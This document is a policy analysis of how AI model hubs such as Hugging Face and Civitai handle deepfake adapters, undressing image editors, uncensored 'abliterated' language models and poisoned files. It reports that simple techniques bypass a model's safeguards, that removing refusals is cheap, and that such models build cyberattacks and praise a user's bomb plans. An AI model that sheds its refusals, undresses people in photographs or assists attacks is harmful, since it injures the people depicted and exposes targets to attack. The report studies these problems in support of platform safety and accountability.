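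By June 2026 little seemed to have changed. Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* described more adapters of the same kind, none behind an age check. Sharing sexual images of someone without their consent was illegal in the US and the UK, but neither country had a ban in force on distributing the tools that make them. The UK had passed one but not yet implemented it. Public access to these adapters therefore depended mainly on Hugging Face's own policy.

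### Paid requests

Civitai users could also pay for models that nobody had made yet. Through a feature called Bounties, a user described what they wanted and offered a reward in the site's virtual currency, which cost one dollar per thousand units. Others then competed to fill the request. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) covers 4,847 of these requests, posted between October 2023 and January 2025.

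To find requests to depict real people, the researchers, at Indiana University and Stanford, had a language model sort the requests by theme. One person then checked every request the model had marked as a deepfake. This left 323 deepfake requests, about 7% of the total. Of these, 289 targeted women and 31 targeted men. Only 24 were openly sexual.

That last number is probably too low. The language model rejected very explicit pictures, so for requests Civitai had rated as adult, Ghosh and colleagues gave it only the title and description. If one of these requests identified the woman only through an attached photograph, the model could not recognise her. A supplier could also answer an innocent-looking request with an explicit adapter, and the study did not examine what suppliers delivered.

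As a safeguard for requests involving real people, Civitai used a notice that only work-safe images were allowed, with instructions for the person depicted on how to ask for removal. The notice appeared on 86% of the non-sexual deepfake requests but only 58% of the sexual ones (14 of 24). In August 2024 Civitai prohibited requests for depictions of real people, but Ghosh and colleagues report that such requests were still on the site when they wrote their paper.

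Buyers paid an average of only $6 per adult request, although some seem to have made further payments that the researchers could not track. Most requests on the site were for LoRA adapters, which a buyer can keep using and pass on to others, so one small payment could lead to any number of pictures.

Consent was hard to establish even when buyers claimed to have it. Three users said they were asking for an adapter of themselves. After other users questioned his request, a fourth said the woman in the photographs was his wife. Civitai's request pages gave her no way to confirm or deny this.

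### The AI Forensics audit of Spaces

Someone who uses a deepfake adapter has to install image software or rent a server, but a visitor to a Space on Hugging Face only has to upload a photograph and type a request. In July 2026 the European non-profit AI Forensics published an audit of these pages, *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026). Its three tests covered the safeguards in Spaces, the abilities of the models behind them and the requests that visitors make.

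| Question | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do Spaces have safeguards? | A language model read the code of popular Spaces that produce images or video | 3% checked the finished picture; none checked the request or the uploaded photograph |
| Will the models undress someone? | One plain request, with an AI-generated photograph, to the models behind the nine top-ranked image editors | Seven of nine complied |
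| What do visitors ask for? | The researchers ran their own image-editing Spaces for a week and logged requests | 73% of 1,081 requests were sexual |

The first test covered nearly 500 Spaces, so only about 15 of them checked their output. A Space's code wouldn't show whether the model it uses was trained to refuse harmful requests, or whether an outside service it calls has its own filter. The language model that read the code may also have made mistakes. Bouchaud and Semenzin chose the most-liked Spaces for each kind of task, so the result describes the Spaces visitors are likely to encounter better than it describes all 1.5 million.

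The second test addressed part of this problem by trying the models directly. It covered only nine models, and one request with one photograph can't show how often each would comply. But the request was blunt and used no tricks, and seven of the nine leading editors complied. Stan (2026) points out in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* that ChatGPT and Google's Gemini refuse requests of this kind. Given these results, a more thorough test could hardly make the nine editors look safe.

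For the third test, the researchers' Spaces looked like ordinary image editors but always returned an error message. A model classified users' requests, and the researchers checked a sample of its decisions. Of the sexual requests, 83% were attempts to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the photograph, and 95% of those people were women. In 6.7% of the sexual requests, or roughly 50, the target was a minor. Recognisable public figures appeared in only 3.6% of requests, which suggests that studies of celebrity models miss most of the people at risk.

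Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73% a lower bound, because they hadn't advertised their Spaces for sexual use. It could also be too high. Every request failed, so some visitors may have reworded the same request several times. The researchers removed duplicates, but to protect visitors' privacy they logged no accounts or addresses, so they couldn't tell how many people made the 1,081 requests. People whom ChatGPT has refused also have to look elsewhere, whereas someone who wants to remove the background from a holiday photograph can use any mainstream tool. The 73% is therefore good evidence that many people come to unmoderated image editors for sexual use, but it doesn't measure how people use Hugging Face in general.

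Some of the photographs may have been AI-generated, so it is also unclear how many showed real people. The researchers saw no evidence about consent either way. They argue that visitors had every reason to believe the tools worked and so were seriously trying to make the images.

The audit also found that users had posted written comparisons of undressing services on the site, scoring each on cost and on how well it preserved the victim's face. A moderator could judge these pages just by reading them.

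### Could Hugging Face filter its Spaces?

Hugging Face reportedly replied that it was not technically possible to filter prompts or scan outputs across the whole platform. It also acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards some image-editor developers had adopted, and said it was working on the problem. Both statements appear in a letter to the company from a senator on the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), which cites WIRED's report on the audit as their source.

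The company's technical objection has some merit. Developers write their own code for Spaces, so requests don't pass through a single channel where Hugging Face could place a filter. A filter would also have to distinguish abuse from legitimate adult content. Some people make sexual images of invented characters or of themselves, and Bouchaud and Semenzin say they don't object to this.

AI Forensics answered in August with a different approach. Instead of filtering every visitor's request, Bouchaud and Faddoul (2026), in *Automated Detection of NCII Capability*, proposed testing each Space to find out what it is willing to do ("NCII" stands for non-consensual intimate imagery). Their system submits a test photograph with a request to undress the person, then checks the result for two things:

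1. Is the new picture sexual?
2. Does it still show the same face as the original?

If both answers are yes, the Space can produce this kind of abuse. The second check is meant to distinguish deepfakes of real people from explicit pictures of nobody in particular.

Automatic testing is feasible because most Spaces share some software. Of the 55 image editors trending on Hugging Face, 83% used Gradio, a toolkit that lets other programs operate a Space. Bouchaud and Faddoul built a prototype testing tool and used it to find several Spaces that would undress people in images.

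The researchers concede that the system would miss some editors. About one in six of the trending ones did not use Gradio. The system also needs a photograph, so it doesn't cover models that have already learned a celebrity's face. Somebody has to decide how similar two faces must be and what counts as sexual, and some of the degrading requests in the audit involved no nudity. The researchers published no error rates, so the number of harmless editors the system would flag is unknown.

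Hugging Face and AI Forensics can both be right, because they are describing different tasks. The company would find it very hard to inspect every request to every Space, but it could test the most popular image editors every week. A developer could respond by making a Space appear safe during tests, as some malware does. But most developers of image editors are not trying to hide anything, and many may never have added a safety check. Telling those developers that their Space failed a test and asking them to add a check could be enough.

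Loupia (2026) reports in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* that France's High Commissioner for Children referred the findings to the European Commission and two French authorities.

### Where Hugging Face draws the line on uncensored models

In July 2026, more than 6,500 models on Hugging Face were tagged as uncensored, "abliterated" or something similar, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). This was roughly 0.2% of the models on the site. The count leaves out altered models whose makers did not use the tags, but it may include several repackaged copies of the same model.

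Hugging Face's policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. Whether a model breaks the rule therefore depends on what its maker designed it for. A model whose refusals have been removed will write malicious code if asked, but it will also answer a nurse's question about lethal doses or help a novelist with a violent scene. Removing refusals doesn't show that the maker intended any one of these uses.

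A rule against add-ons whose stated purpose is harm applies Gorwa and Veale's intended-use test, which depends on what the uploader chooses to write. Two copies of the same weights could be treated differently if one uploader wrote about hacking and the other wrote nothing. The rule still helps by stopping uploaders from openly advertising a model as a weapon to people searching for one.

In early October 2026 Hugging Face removed a version of the powerful Chinese model GLM-5.3 that its maker had explicitly marketed for offensive cyber operations. Stokel-Walker found in November that the same account still offered another version of GLM-5.3, modified to remove refusals. Users had to accept conditions before downloading it, and the maker claimed that it refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. Keeping this version is consistent with the policy, because its name described what the maker had removed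 rather than how people should use it. It also shows how little the policy affects what people can download, because the two versions may have almost the same capabilities.

Other models that stayed online are harder to reconcile with the policy. Several developers advertised theirs for offensive hacking, as the maker of the removed model had. The makers of one said they had tested it by having it produce working ransomware and programs that record keystrokes. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one model and left the others.

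One possible explanation is that "offensive" has an innocent meaning in computer security. Companies hire specialists to attack their systems, with permission, so that they can fix weaknesses before criminals find them. The policy forbids *unauthorised* access, and a model for these specialists could have much the same description as one for criminals. But the same reasoning would have justified keeping the removed model. Without an explanation from the company, uploaders can't tell what is allowed, and outsiders can't tell whether Hugging Face is applying a rule or responding to complaints about particular models.

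### What GLM-5.3 can do

Uncensored models matter more as the models they are built on improve. Z.ai, the Chinese company that made GLM-5.3, delayed releasing the weights by two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In the meantime, the company gave selected security partners access under controlled conditions.

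After the release, Anthropic tested the model and published its findings on 29 September. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, concluded that it could build complete cyberattacks by itself. They compared it with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had given only to trusted defenders because of similar abilities. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, sets out Anthropic's main figures:

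| Anthropic's test | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Building a working attack on a known flaw in part of the Chrome browser | 50 of 410 attempts (12%) | 56 of 410 attempts (14%) |
| Taking full control of open-source programs, 100 tasks | 4% | 6% |

GLM-5.3's predecessor had scored zero on the second test. In a separate session, one of Anthropic's researchers set GLM-5.3 to work on a popular browser for a day and spent less than an hour supervising it. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

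Fasano and colleagues also tested GLM-5.3's safeguards. Simple techniques got past them between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with safeguards. Stokel-Walker notes that once the researchers had removed GLM-5.3's refusals, it complied with every harmful request in another set of tests. Vonk puts the cost of removing the refusals at about $1,200.

Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, so it has a commercial interest in showing that open models are dangerous. However, Z.ai's own delay supports the main finding. So does an assessment by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which, twelve days before Anthropic published, had rated GLM-5.3 as exceptionally capable for an open model.

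There is less evidence of damage in the real world. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports that on 6 October, more than a month after the model's release, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert observed that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks does count against predictions of immediate disaster, but five or six weeks is a short time, and investigators who find malicious code often can't tell which model wrote it.

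If attackers can usually get past the original model's safeguards with simple techniques, moderators who remove the uncensored copies but keep the original will not stop many skilled attackers. The removals would mainly affect people who don't know those techniques or can't be bothered to use them.

### The case for hosting uncensored models

Supporters' most practical argument is that honest people need these models. A security analyst who asks an ordinary model to explain a piece of ransomware may be refused, because the model can't tell the analyst from a criminal. WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* mentions cybersecurity research and catching criminals as legitimate uses, and says police may use an altered model to simulate a terrorist attack. *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026) reports that Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing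 refusals, says most of the demand comes from legitimate research. He has an interest in saying so, and there are no public figures on who downloads these models or why. But Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey who is worried about the models, also accepts that they help professionals investigate vulnerabilities.

Weidmann also argues from freedom, calling a model's safety training "censorship" and comparing AI to a search engine, which people can use for many purposes. "Censorship" describes some refusals better than others. In February 2025, the Hugging Face user Nafnlaus (2025) complained in *Please tell me that HF doesn't actually humour reports from PRC nationalists* about a report against a dataset meant to remove political censorship from Chinese models. A rule against removing any refusal would have protected that censorship along with refusals to help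 build bombs. A marketplace that wants to ban uncensored models therefore needs to specify which refusals uploaders may not remove.

Defenders of open models also warn against leaving the technology to a few companies. In Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026), Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change calls this the clearest argument for openness. The argument is a good reason for a hub to host GLM-5.3, but a weaker reason to host a version without refusals, since anyone who distrusts large companies can run the original at home.

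The argument most relevant to marketplaces is that removal is futile. Anyone with the original weights, some skill and about $1,200 can make another uncensored copy. A commentator for Lawfare calls keeping dangerous models away from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and would rather have governments strengthen the security of computer systems. Better security is worthwhile whatever marketplaces do, but governments can pursue it while marketplaces take down models advertised for crime, so the argument doesn't settle whether marketplaces should remove them.

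### The case against

Woodward accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but he objects to offering the finished model to everybody and thinks Hugging Face should discuss this. The Gradient made the same point about GPT-4chan.

The deepfake figures from Civitai suggest that this convenience can matter even when an add-on is easy to make. There, 2,804 accounts uploaded all 34,439 celebrity models, and users downloaded them 14.9 million times, or about 5,300 times for each uploader. One person may account for many downloads, and some downloaders could have trained an adapter if they had needed to, but most users evidently relied on somebody else's work even though training took little time and few photographs. Removing refusals from a large language model takes more money and skill than training a face adapter, so the share of users who depend on ready-made copies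 may be at least as high.

Abuse of uncensored models is also foreseeable, because criminals have already used them. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of uncensored models in cybercrime, cites an earlier analysis of 212 real-world cases that identified eight language models behind criminal AI services. The services helped customers write phishing emails, build fake websites and produce attack code, and some ran on uncensored models. A hub that hosts thousands of such models should expect criminals to use some of them, although it usually won't know which.

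Altered models may also put their own users at risk. Hunter, a researcher at the US terrorism research centre NCITE, told WNYC how jarring it was to see one cheerfully praise a user's idea of building a bomb. Hunter worries that such a model might encourage somebody with no other social contact further down a dark path. Search engines don't praise their users' plans, so the comparison with them is weakest here.

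Publishing a model is also irreversible. A company that runs a closed model can screen requests and shut down abusive accounts, but no one can do either for a copy that a user has downloaded. 何 reports that Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, told Stokel-Walker's publication that the benefits of models without safeguards do not outweigh the risks, partly for this reason.

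Some of the legitimate uses could continue without public downloads. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Z.ai gave its security partners similar access before it released the weights. But programmes like these favour large organisations, and independent researchers and students may never get in. The strength of the research argument depends largely on how many honest users would be left out, and nobody has published an estimate.

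Andrew Arditi, whose 2024 research helped explain how models refuse requests, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn". He wants researchers to look for a middle way between models that their developers fully control and models with almost no restrictions. For example, a model might discuss malware freely with a security analyst but still refuse to help with a biological weapon. Most uncensored models on Hugging Face don't offer this middle way, because their makers advertise removing refusals in general.

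The arguments for hosting are much weaker when the add-on is a sexual deepfake adapter. An uncensored language model has many possible uses, and its maker may not know which one a user has in mind, but an adapter for making pornographic images of a particular woman has one main use, and she has not agreed to it. Researchers who study such adapters don't need them to be publicly downloadable, as Hawkins and colleagues showed by completing their study without generating any images. User freedom is a poor defence too, because the person harmed is not the user. Hugging Face's rules already reflect this difference, so a moderator who finds such an adapter can remove it without a difficult judgement.

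## What makes a marketplace remove an add-on, and does removal work?

Most of the large removals on record followed outside pressure, and payment companies have had the biggest effect. Removing an add-on makes it harder to find, but people who have downloaded it keep their copies and can upload them elsewhere. The best-documented example is Civitai, which banned models of real people in May 2025 and deleted at least 50,000 of them. By July, users had re-uploaded about 5,000 of them to Hugging Face.

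### How payment companies changed Civitai's rules

Civitai had already lost a supplier over its content in December 2023, when OctoML, which provided the computing power for its image generator, dropped it. Days earlier, a press investigation had found that people could use Civitai to make images that might count as child pornography. OctoML had at first planned to stay and add safeguards, according to Engadget's *Controversial AI image platform Civitai dropped by its cloud computing provider*. Civitai carried on without OctoML, since many companies rent out computing power.

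Card payments were much harder to replace. In spring 2025, payment processors, the companies that handle websites' card transactions, pressed Civitai to tighten its rules. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reports that the site banned content depicting incest, self-harm and certain fetishes. It also stopped people earning money from content that showed real people, and made that content harder to find.

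This didn't satisfy the payment processor, which cut Civitai off. From 23 May, users could no longer use cards to buy the site's virtual currency or start new memberships, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*.

On 22 May Civitai announced that it would remove every model and image of a real person. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) called the change "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and said it had to be complete within the week. It also cited the Take It Down Act, which President Trump had just signed, and the EU's AI Act. The payment deadline explains the timing better than either law, because the American act covers intimate pictures, not the models that make them, and the AI Act did not then prohibit such models.

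Civitai's ban covered private people as well as celebrities, and innocent content as well as sexual content. It also applied to fan art of film characters, such as Harrison Ford's Indiana Jones. This broad rule was easier to apply than the old one because moderators no longer had to guess how someone would use a person's likeness. But it also removed models that people might have wanted for satire, including two of Vladimir Putin.

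Civitai's ban on content depicting real people has a gap, which Maiberg (2025) pointed out at the time in *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. An automatic check can't tell that an adapter depicts a real person if that person isn't well known, and a moderator looking at sample pictures of a stranger may not be able to tell either.

Payment companies can act within days, and a website that depends on card payments can hardly ignore them. But they aren't accountable to the public, and their demands at Civitai went well beyond non-consensual images to include fetish content that harmed no specific person. Their influence also varies by site. Losing card payments from individuals would probably hurt Hugging Face less than it hurt Civitai, because Hugging Face has many business customers.

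### Reports from journalists and researchers

Marketplaces have removed many of the add-ons that journalists and researchers reported to them, even though these groups can't cut off a site's income. OpenAI removed 73% of the custom GPTs on a list it received in September 2024, and two skill marketplaces removed all 157 skills that researchers had called malicious.

Hugging Face has been less consistent. After Transformer reported deepfake models on the site in July 2025, the company left some up, including a video model that referred to a film released when an actress was 15. Transformer then looked again at the uploaders' accounts and found many more models clearly intended for sexual deepfakes. The company had apparently dealt with only some of the reported models and had not checked what else their uploaders had posted.

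WIRED reported in July 2026 that some pages promoting undressing services disappeared after its reporter contacted Hugging Face, though WIRED couldn't tell whether its questions were the reason.

The company's decisions about political figures have also been uneven. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* describes an earlier case in which the company took down several models that could imitate the Chinese president singing. One of its founders said that impersonating someone without consent broke the terms of use, but models that could imitate President Biden singing stayed online. If the terms do forbid impersonation without consent, they would also cover most celebrity adapters, sexual or not.

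### From Civitai to Hugging Face

Civitai's users had some warning of the ban. Earlier in May, when Civitai said it would have to change its rules, a group of users began organising on the chat service Discord to save the site's models. Civitai had promised to keep the banned models available for a short time, but only to their uploaders, and it hid many sooner than the group expected. One member told others that "many thousands" could not be backed up.

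Users of a Telegram channel for making non-consensual pornography also found that the models were already gone. Maiberg reported that one prolific member complained of being badly affected, and thought the ban would seriously hamper this activity, but only temporarily. A slower removal would have given the archivists time to save more models.

By July the archive group had hundreds of members and was still moving models to Hugging Face. 404 Media found more than 5,000 models there with the help of Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, researchers at the University of Zurich who had compiled a list of the models Civitai deleted. Most depicted female celebrities or lesser-known internet personalities.

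The uploaders had given the models neutral names, so someone who searched Hugging Face for an actress would not have found the model of her, and a moderator who opened its page would have seen nothing about her. A separate website held the original names and sample pictures, which showed what each model was for, and linked them to the new copies.

Renaming a file doesn't change its contents, however. The Zurich list included each model's fingerprint, so Hugging Face could have checked its own files against those fingerprints. Hugging Face did not respond to 404 Media's questions about whether it would moderate the models. The models were still available more than a week after that report.

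Hugging Face had a partial excuse because its policy forbids sexual content made without consent but, as 404 Media noted, had no explicit ban on models of real people. A model with a bland name and no pornographic description might therefore comply, but the adapters with explicit file names that Transformer found violated the policy.

Many other model makers moved to Tensor.Art, a site much like Civitai, after the ban, according to 404 Media (2025). 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that in July Tensor.Art also "temporarily" restricted pornographic models and models of celebrities because of the same kind of pressure. Hugging Face remained attractive partly because it had not imposed similar restrictions.

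### Where the two sites stand now

In October 2025, Civitai responded to the loss of card payments by turning Civitai Green, its site for non-sexual content, into a separate platform that accepts credit cards. Civitai (2025) said the main site would stay "freedom-first" and require a different virtual currency for making sexual images.

Civitai seems to have split further in April 2026. Sogni's *The creator-first Civitai alternative* says that the full catalogue moved to a second web address, where users can pay only in cryptocurrency. Sogni is trying to win over Civitai's users, so its account deserves some caution, but Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes* show that the second address was in use by July.

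If Sogni is right, the payment companies' influence had a limit. Civitai removed models of real people to keep negotiating, but it turned to cryptocurrency rather than remove its adult content. A site that no longer takes cards also has less reason to comply with a card processor's next demand. Civitai has said it hopes to bring back some models of real people once it can verify that those people consent.

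Hugging Face still hosts models of real people. Benjamin Shultz, lead researcher at the American Sunlight Project, told WIRED in July 2026 that dozens of models on the site named the people they could depict. Their sample pictures were suggestive but not explicit, which Shultz thought might be a way to avoid moderators' attention. His count includes only models that name a person, so it would leave out the renamed models from Civitai.

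### Did total access fall?

Nobody has published the data needed to tell whether removal works. About one in ten models deleted from Civitai is known to have reappeared on Hugging Face within two months, but those models could account for much more than a tenth of the downloads, because the people archiving them had good reason to save popular models first. If downloads on Civitai were as uneven as on ClawHub, where the top tenth of skills received 47% of downloads, the archived models could have accounted for nearly half of the deleted models' downloads.

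The saved copies were also less convenient. Before the ban, someone browsing Civitai could come across a celebrity model with sample pictures and comments from other users. Afterwards, they had to know the archive existed. This would discourage a curious visitor more than a member of a Telegram channel where people share such links.

The 14.9 million downloads that Hawkins and colleagues counted provide a baseline of nearly 600,000 a month. Researchers could compare this with the period after the ban as follows:

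1. Search the main hubs every month for exact copies of the models on the Zurich list, and count each according to how often people had downloaded it from Civitai.
2. Add up the downloads of those copies and of any new models of real people.
3. Compare the total with Civitai's monthly downloads before May 2025.

The first step would show how much of the old supply remained, and the other two would show how much of it people still used. All three would miss private sharing and slightly altered files.

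I think the limited evidence suggests that these adapters did become harder to get, at least for casual users. Thousands of models were lost, and the most similar alternative soon stopped allowing them.

Even so, deepfakes may have become easier to make, because visitors to an image-editing Space can make one from a photograph without an adapter. Few of the people they target are famous, so a fall in downloads of celebrity adapters wouldn't show whether these victims were any safer. Reports to police and helplines would measure the harm more directly, although many victims never learn that the pictures exist.

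### Other ways that removed add-ons return

Anyone with a copy of a file can upload it to another hub. People copied GPT-4chan before Hugging Face blocked it, and one of the poisoned GGUF files from November 2026 was still on Ollama after Hugging Face disabled the original.

Uploaders can also open new accounts. In the cryptocurrency-mining campaign of autumn 2026, 19 more malicious repositories appeared within days of a takedown. Sometimes uploaders don't need to. About a month after Hugging Face removed the model marketed for cyberattacks, Stokel-Walker found that its maker had just updated another uncensored model on the same account.

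Custom GPTs seem to return after removal less often than adapters do, since only five of 1,634 builders are known to have replaced theirs. One likely reason is that users never receive a custom GPT's files, so usually only the builder can put it back. Any of the thousands of people who downloaded an adapter can upload it again.

Deleting an account can create a new risk if the marketplace lets a stranger register its name. Many programs fetch a model by account name and model name, so they may start downloading the stranger's files. A marketplace can avoid this by never reissuing account names, and developers can protect themselves by specifying the exact version they want.

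### Why nobody can recall a downloaded copy

A downloaded model keeps working after the hub removes its listing, because it runs without contacting the hub and the hub can't delete copies from people's computers. OpenAI, by contrast, can switch off a custom GPT for everybody at once.

| Add-on | Where it runs | What removal stops | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and LoRA adapters | The user's own or rented computer | New downloads from that site | Every copy already downloaded |
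| Skills | The user's computer, through an agent | New installations from that site | Copies already installed |
| Spaces | Usually Hugging Face's servers | Use by visitors | Any copies of the code and the model |
| Custom GPTs | OpenAI's servers | All use | The builder's own instructions and files |
| Plugins | The developer's servers, connected to ChatGPT | Use through ChatGPT | The outside service and any data it has received |

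Hugging Face could disable an undressing Space for every visitor at once, even though it can't recall the model behind it. This makes Spaces one of the places where its moderation could have the most effect.

A hub often can't warn the people who have a copy, because anyone can download most public models without signing in. Gated models are an exception, since users have to identify themselves first. A warning also wouldn't persuade many people to delete a deepfake adapter they had asked for. Biometric Update reports that a study of paid requests on Civitai found 86% of those for deepfakes involved LoRA adapters, which buyers can keep.

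### European law

According to Bouchaud and Semenzin, the European Parliament gave final approval on 16 June 2026 to a ban on AI systems that digitally undress people, due to apply from 2 December. The ban was part of a package of changes to the AI Act. In July, the Council, which represents the member states' governments, still had to formally adopt it.

The ban covers systems designed to make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, and systems without reasonable safeguards against making non-consensual images. The safeguard rule matters more for Hugging Face, where most of the image editors that undressed people in AI Forensics' test were presented as general tools.

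Bouchaud and Semenzin describe the ban as aimed at the companies that develop these systems and the people who use them to make such images. It is less clear whether the ban covers a site that only hosts the systems. Stan reported the objection that banning apps misses the point when the tools are available upstream, on Hugging Face. A developer who publishes an undressing Space seems to fall within the ban. Hugging Face could argue that it did not build the Space, and a regulator could reply that Hugging Face runs the Space on its own servers.

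The AI Act leaves in place the protection that hosts have under the Digital Services Act. A host isn't liable for illegal content it doesn't know about, but it can lose this protection if it learns of the content and doesn't act quickly. Governments may not require a host to monitor everything its users upload. A host must give people a way to report illegal content and must explain its removals to the uploaders. Platforms larger than a small business must also suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content.

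The Digital Services Act relies on other laws to define what is illegal, so an adapter that only breaks Hugging Face's own rules doesn't trigger these duties. The new ban could affect hosts indirectly. If it makes a particular undressing tool illegal, a precise report would give the host knowledge of that tool, and the host would then have to act or risk liability. It still wouldn't have to look for similar tools.

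A separate EU directive from 2024 gives member states until June 2027 to make it a crime to create and publish sexual deepfakes of people without their consent. The directive concerns the deepfakes themselves, so it doesn't settle what a host should do about a model that can make them.

### British and American law

Britain has gone further toward treating the tool itself as criminal. Its existing law on child abuse imagery may already cover some image models, and in 2025 the government proposed an offence of making, possessing or supplying a tool made to produce child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. Prosecutors would have to show that someone had made or adapted the tool for that purpose, not that the model contains an illegal picture. Proving that purpose would be easier for an adapter with an explicit description than for a general image model.

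The Online Safety Act requires services that let users share content to assess the risk of illegal material and remove it swiftly once they know about it. Ofcom, the regulator, can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue.

American hosts have more protection because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally prevents people from suing a website over content its users posted. Section 230 doesn't block federal criminal prosecutions. Federal law requires sites to report child sexual abuse material they become aware of, but not to search for it.

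Section 230 applies more clearly to a hub that stores other people's files than to one that runs them. When a Space produces a picture on Hugging Face's servers, a victim could argue that the company helped create it. The company could reply that the developer supplied the model and the visitor supplied the request.

Since May 2026, the Take It Down Act has required sites to remove non-consensual intimate images, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request from the person depicted. This could apply to a sexual sample picture on a model's page, but the Act doesn't require the site to remove the model that made the picture, even if that model is an adapter made to depict the same person.

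### Senator Hassan's letter and the French referral

After AI Forensics published its audit, politicians began to press Hugging Face directly. On 30 July 2026 Senator Maggie Hassan, the senior Democrat on Congress's Joint Economic Committee, wrote to Clément Delangue, its chief executive. She asked what review a Space went through before the public could use it, and whether the company had ever tried the filtering that it reportedly called impossible. She also asked how many tools it had found that could make non-consensual intimate images, how many it had removed, and how a victim could report one.

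Answers to Hassan's letter would fill some of the largest gaps in what outsiders know about the site. For example, they don't know how many tools Hugging Face has identified, so they can't tell whether it removes most of them or only those that the press reports on. Hassan set a deadline of 20 August, but no reply appears to have been published. The letter was a request, so the company had no legal obligation to answer.

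In France, the High Commissioner for Children, Sarah El Haïry, took the same findings to authorities with more power. According to Loupia, these included the European Commission; Pharos, the police service for reporting illegal content online; and Arcom, the regulator that oversees the Digital Services Act in France.

### Nvidia's agreement to buy Hugging Face

On 3 September 2026 Nvidia announced that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised to keep the site open to models from every developer and said that users would not have to use Nvidia's chips. He wrote that Nvidia's resources could help improve "platform reliability, safety, model evaluation" and other services, but he did not commit to reviewing uploads, removing deepfake tools or publishing enforcement figures.

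Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face had not closed by late October. Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, wrote that the US Justice Department was asking whether the deal would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use the site to hurt rivals. Nvidia expected to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

The department is concerned about competition because so many models pass through Hugging Face, which is also what makes it useful for moderation. Nvidia could easily afford more reviewers and more scanning. It also has a commercial reason to keep the catalogue large, because people who run open models need chips. A promise to welcome every developer's models doesn't prevent Nvidia from removing harmful ones, but uploaders who object to a removal will probably quote it.

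## What can a marketplace do besides scanning?

A safer file format is the alternative with the best evidence behind it. Safetensors files, unlike pickle files, can't run code when someone opens them, and about nine in ten popular new models on Hugging Face come without any pickle files. No format can do the same for skills, because most skills need to run code to be useful. Marketplaces can instead restrict what a skill contains or can access, check who published it, or admit only a small selection. Most of these measures protect the person who installs an add-on and do nothing about a deepfake adapter that works as advertised.

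### Safer file formats

A safetensors file has a header, which describes the tables of numbers in the model, followed by the numbers themselves. The header can't exceed 100 megabytes, according to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026). The loading program reads the header and copies the numbers into memory, but never runs code from the file. This protects users even from new tricks, which a scanner's list of dangerous functions can't catch.

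Estimates of how many models still use pickle depend on which models researchers count. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) looked at every Hugging Face repository with at least 1,000 downloads a month in March 2025. It found pickle files in 44.9% of them, and 21% had no other format. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted only popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, and found pickle files in 929 of 10,023 (9.3%).

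These figures suggest that most developers of popular new models have stopped using pickle. They don't mean that pickle use fell from 45% to 9% in little more than a year, because the earlier count includes old models that people still download. Pickle may be more common among less popular uploads, since Ohayon and colleagues found more new pickle files than safetensors files across the whole site. The most downloaded pickle file that Qin and colleagues found came from OpenAI and had 7.2 million downloads a month. Nvidia and IBM also published pickle files.

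Old models will keep pickle in use for years. As of March 2025, people were downloading repositories with pickle files 2.1 billion times a month, according to Kellas and colleagues. Most of those downloads were of repositories that also had a safetensors version, which many users may have loaded instead. But more than 400 million were of repositories with only pickle.

Using safetensors from the start takes honest publishers little effort. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reported that it also loads models about 100 times faster on an ordinary processor. Converting an old model takes some effort, though, and its owner may no longer care about it. Hugging Face built a tool that converts models and sends their owners requests to accept the new files. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) found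 that owners had not accepted 83.5% of those requests.

Hugging Face could refuse new pickle uploads while keeping the old ones. This would inconvenience far fewer developers now than a few years ago. It would be easier still if PyTorch could save models as safetensors by itself, which the format's developers are working on with the PyTorch team.

The format does nothing about the separate Python code that some models need. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, found such code in 36,697 of about 2.1 million Hugging Face repositories (1.74%). They also tested these repositories with several scanners that Hugging Face uses. The scanners reported nothing in the code that runs when a model loads, because they mainly inspect the model files. The cryptocurrency miners of autumn 2026 spread through this kind of separate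 Python code.

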